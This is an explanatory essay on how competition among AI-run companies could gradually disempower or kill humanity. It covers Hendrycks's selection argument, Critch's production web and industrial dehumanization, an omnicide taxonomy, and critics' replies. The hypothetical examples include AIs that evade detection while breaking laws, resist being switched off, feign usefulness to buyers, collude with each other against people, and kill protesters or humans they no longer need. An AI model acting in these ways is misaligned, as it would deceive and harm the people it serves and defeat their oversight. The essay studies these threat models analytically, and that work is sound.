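Institutions that no longer depended on people might neglect them for centuries without making the planet unlivable, but competition could turn that neglect into extinction. If companies that spend nothing on human welfare grow faster than companies that spend money on it, they could end up using most of the world's land and energy, leaving people too little to survive, even if no owner and no AI wanted anyone to die.

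### Selection among AI systems and companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, makes this case with the theory of evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

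Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so their systems will differ. Developers modify their old models and copy their rivals' methods, so new systems will resemble old ones. Customers will adopt some systems far more widely than others. He compares this with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same base as Chrome. The companies that use AI meet the conditions too, since they vary, imitate each other and grow at different speeds.

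Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The two AIs usually behave alike, but the competitor gains whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. An AI that its operators find hard to switch off will also stay in use longer than one they can easily do without. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at others' expense, even if the system has no selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that people understand less well.

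Evolution has also often produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Animals return favours, help their relatives and work in groups that do better than loners. An AI far more capable than any human would gain little from human favours. It would have more in common with other AIs than with people, and a group of AIs would probably do better without human members. AIs might therefore evolve to cooperate with each other but not with people.

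A small difference in growth can have a large effect over time. Suppose AI-run companies that spend nothing on people start with 1% of the market and grow by 20% a year, while all others grow by 5%. They reach half the market after

ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.05) ≈ 34 years,

and 99% after another 34. The slower companies would still be growing, so the danger would come only when the faster ones outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as farmland.

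### A web of companies that trade with each other

Critch described a similar process two years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software first advises managers and then replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. Critch calls the result a "production web", which can eventually run without input from the rest of the economy.

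People are slow to object because they are doing well. The companies sell them cheap goods and give departing workers generous retirement packages, so nobody can prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time the danger is obvious, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them. Production continues until it uses up something that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

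Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending, to show how little the details matter. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the others follow to keep up. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down a single company would not stop the production web, because a competitor would take over its business.

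Competition has led people to destroy things they depended on before. Every company that fished for cod off Newfoundland wanted cod to be there the following year, but a competitor might catch any fish it left. By 1992 the stock had fallen to about 1% of its earlier level. Canada then closed the fishery, and more than 30,000 people lost their jobs. The Canadian government had controlled most of the fishing grounds since 1977 and had the power to prevent the collapse, but it acted too late, partly because its scientists had overestimated the number of fish.

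Oxygen is the least convincing item on Critch's list. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Burning 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon from coal, oil and gas, near the upper end of estimates of what lies underground, would use only about 3% of that oxygen, and the resulting carbon dioxide would be a far greater danger. Farmland is a much more serious concern, because solar panels could cover it.

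### Whether obedient AIs would let their owners die

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) groups sudden takeover by one system and gradual handover to many under the "extinction doctrine", but their premises are quite different. Sudden takeover requires a superintelligence to have a goal that conflicts with human survival and to seize the power to achieve it. In Critch's account of gradual handover, companies need only keep competing. Their AIs do not have to seek power, and he thinks each could do roughly what its owner asked.

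Hendrycks's argument falls between these two. The AIs he describes might well seek power, but the cause would be the spread of power-seeking systems, not an accident in one system's training. This supports the indifference premise in a different way, since even if one developer learned how to build AIs that cared about people, less scrupulous developers could still build others that outcompeted them.

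Critics of the 2021 essay found its claim about obedient AIs hard to believe. They argued that if a company's AI really worked for the shareholders and food was running out, it would put as much effort into finding them food as into finding electricity for the factories. An honest AI would also warn the board about what was coming.

Critch replied that boards would give up control a little at a time. A board that made its AI wait for approval would lose business to one that didn't, so it would tell the AI to check in less often. Every board would like the others to stop, but they would never manage to agree. The critics answered that an AI that knowingly helps cause its owners' deaths whenever they aren't checking is clearly misaligned.

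The critics seem right about this. An obedient AI might let strangers starve, but not its owner. Competition would therefore end in extinction only if the AIs were misaligned, there was a war, or the owners did not mind if everyone died.

The critics also doubted that looking after people would slow a company's growth much. Suppose two equally large companies could each grow by 20% a year, but one gives 1% of its profits to human welfare and so grows by 19.8%. After a century it would still have 46% of their combined business, and 1% of its profits would be an enormous sum. Competition would therefore do little to eliminate companies that spend this little on people. Competition is much more dangerous if keeping Earth livable means growing far more slowly, as it might before industry can move into space. If the company also had to leave farmland alone and limit its waste heat, and this cut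 its growth to 10%, its share after a century would be less than 0.02%.

### Industries that do not need people

Critch's 2024 essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives a reason why owners might let everyone die. He divides industry into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy consists of the industries machines need to make more machines: mining, materials, property, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy includes farming, health care, education, entertainment and care of the environment. He uses "industrial dehumanization" to mean the growth of the machine economy at the expense of the human economy. Factories that serve only machines do not need clean air or fresh water, so pollution and exhausted resources could kill people as a side effect.

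Critch expects competition to end in human extinction because he thinks 1–10% of people will accept that outcome. He calls their attitude successionism, meaning that they accept machines as a species that will replace humanity. Some of them might care more about their own projects than about anyone's survival, some might think humanity deserves to die, and others might see AIs as humanity's children. Obedient AIs would not solve the problem, because they would obey people like these.

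After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. These conversations are weaker evidence than a survey, and people who say this to a colleague might not act on it. Even if they did, they would need to gain power quickly. If everyone else grew by 5% a year, a group that began with 5% of the economy would have to grow by about 41% a year to reach half of it within ten years.

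Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity dies out through industrial dehumanization. He gives a separate 35% chance that it dies out after losing control of one of the first AGIs. Together, these estimates imply that if humanity avoids extinction from that loss of control, it has a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out through industrial dehumanization. In discussions of his 2021 essay, he had put the chance of extinction through a race between cultures to give up control at 10% or more this century.

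Readers raised several objections in the comments on the LessWrong forum's version of the essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. One thought that technology advanced enough for a fully automated economy would give someone a much faster way to kill everyone, by accident or on purpose. Critch answered that his estimate covers deaths as late as 2050, which leaves time for a slower process. Another reader pointed out that the people who hold most of the world's economic and political power would strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder task might be agreeing that it was coming.

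That last objection is strong, because successionists, if they were a small minority, would need everyone else to stay passive for years while farms closed and air quality declined. Critch wants to prevent extinction by building up industries that serve people, so that powerful companies have a commercial interest in keeping their customers alive. He co-founded a health-care company partly for this reason. When a commenter asked who would protect such industries if people had no power, he agreed that people would have to keep some economic or political power to avoid extinction.

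### Deaths that someone intends

Who could prevent an extinction depends partly on whether anyone intends it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing.

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots outcompete people for land, and most people starve |
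| A state | Drone fleets with automatic rules for retaliation turn a border dispute into a world war |
| An institution | A robotics company fighting several governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
| Individuals | A small group that wants to destroy humanity uses AI assistants to do it |
| An AI | An AI kills people once it no longer needs them, as in *AI 2027* |

Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, count an event as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims. The drone war therefore counts as intentional, although neither government wanted to destroy humanity. Competition still contributes to it, because leaders keep tightening the rules for retaliation to avoid looking weak. Industrial dehumanization could belong to two of the classes, depending on whether an owner intends human extinction as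 a punishment or foresees it and is indifferent.

In one hypothetical example of unintentional deaths, robots become legal persons in 2030 and soon make up most of the workforce, the customers and the voters. In one region after another, solar panels become more profitable than crops. People protest, but the robots outvote them, and machines kill the protesters who turn violent. Within a few years, most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects.

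The story's schedule already looks too fast. In the story, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and eventually make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. That could mean 200,000 robots in a city of ten million, far more than manufacturers now make worldwide in a year. The story also stops short of extinction, since it accounts for only "most" of the remaining people, and nobody would have a reason to search for the last survivors.

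### Who does the selecting

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the main published reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication. Wolves that had to survive on their own stayed dangerous, while dog breeders could favour docile animals. Buyers of AI can likewise favour obedient, harmless systems.

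Maarten Boudry thinks selection would be a better reason for fear than instrumental convergence if it applied to AI. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in software as well as in living things. He and Simon Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

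The Price equation, a general formula for evolution that Hendrycks mentions, helps locate the disagreement. Let *z* be the share of its income that a company spends on human welfare, and *w* the factor by which the company grows in a year. With w̄ as the average growth factor and Δz as the change in a company's own spending share, the average share changes by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if companies that spend a larger share of their income on people grow more slowly. The other term is the average change in that share within companies, weighted toward those that grow faster. Suppose companies in half the economy spend 10% of their income on people and grow by 8% a year, while those in the other half spend nothing on people and grow by 12%. Selection then lowers the average share from 5% to about 4.91% in a year. A law that made every company raise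 its share by 0.1 percentage points a year would more than offset this fall, if it did not change their growth rates.

Hendrycks relies on the covariance term, while Boudry and Friederich point out that people can influence both terms. Customers who avoid harmful companies can make concern profitable, and developers and lawmakers can change how companies behave. Which effect is larger depends on how strong competition is and how much control people still have, and nobody has measured either for an economy run by AI.

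The comparison with domestication also has limits. People bred guard dogs to be gentle with their owners and fierce towards strangers. A company would similarly choose an AI that served it well, and might not care how the AI treated a farmer on another continent. Buyers can also select only for what they can see. Hendrycks notes that an AI can win customers by appearing useful as well as by being useful, and it may get better at appearing useful as it comes to know more than its customers do.

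He also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Developers have since moved to networks that teach themselves, because these perform better, even though nobody fully understands them. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they would give up obedience, which customers pay for and which has improved over the same period.

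### Agreements and limits on pollution

Powerful AIs might also stop competing. A war or a race that ruined the planet would waste resources they could divide instead, and capable AIs might be better than people at making binding agreements. But an agreement among AIs would protect people only if at least one of the parties wanted people to live. In the fastest version of Critch's production web scenario, three automated organisations divide up the Earth and the space above it to avoid a conflict, then cover the planet with factories, and humanity dies.

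If AIs obeyed their owners, they would negotiate on behalf of people who need air and food to survive. One critic of the 2021 essay noted that the United States, its main allies and China control a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI industry. These countries have invaded others over much smaller threats than human extinction, and have avoided a nuclear war that would have destroyed them. If honest AI advisers told their leaders that uncontrolled industry would kill them and their families, only a handful of governments would have to reach a deal to prevent this.

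The record on pollution partly supports this hope. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and they soon had substitutes to sell. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every industry, and emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than when countries signed the first climate treaty in 1992. Limiting an AI-run economy's use of land and energy would be more like limiting carbon dioxide, because it would restrict growth. But governments would have a far stronger motive to succeed if the alternative were everyone's death within decades.

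Humanity could survive even if only some countries protected their people from this competition. A country that kept 1% of the world's cropland for farming could feed about 83 million people, at today's average number of people fed per hectare, however the rest of the world used its land. For everyone to die, competition would have to eliminate every such country, either by conquest or through damage that crosses borders, such as waste heat. A country could stop that damage alone only if it was strong enough to make its neighbours stop causing it. If its economy grew by 5% a year and a neighbour's by 20%, the neighbour's would catch up in about 17 years even if it started at a tenth of the size, so the country would have to act while it was still ahead.
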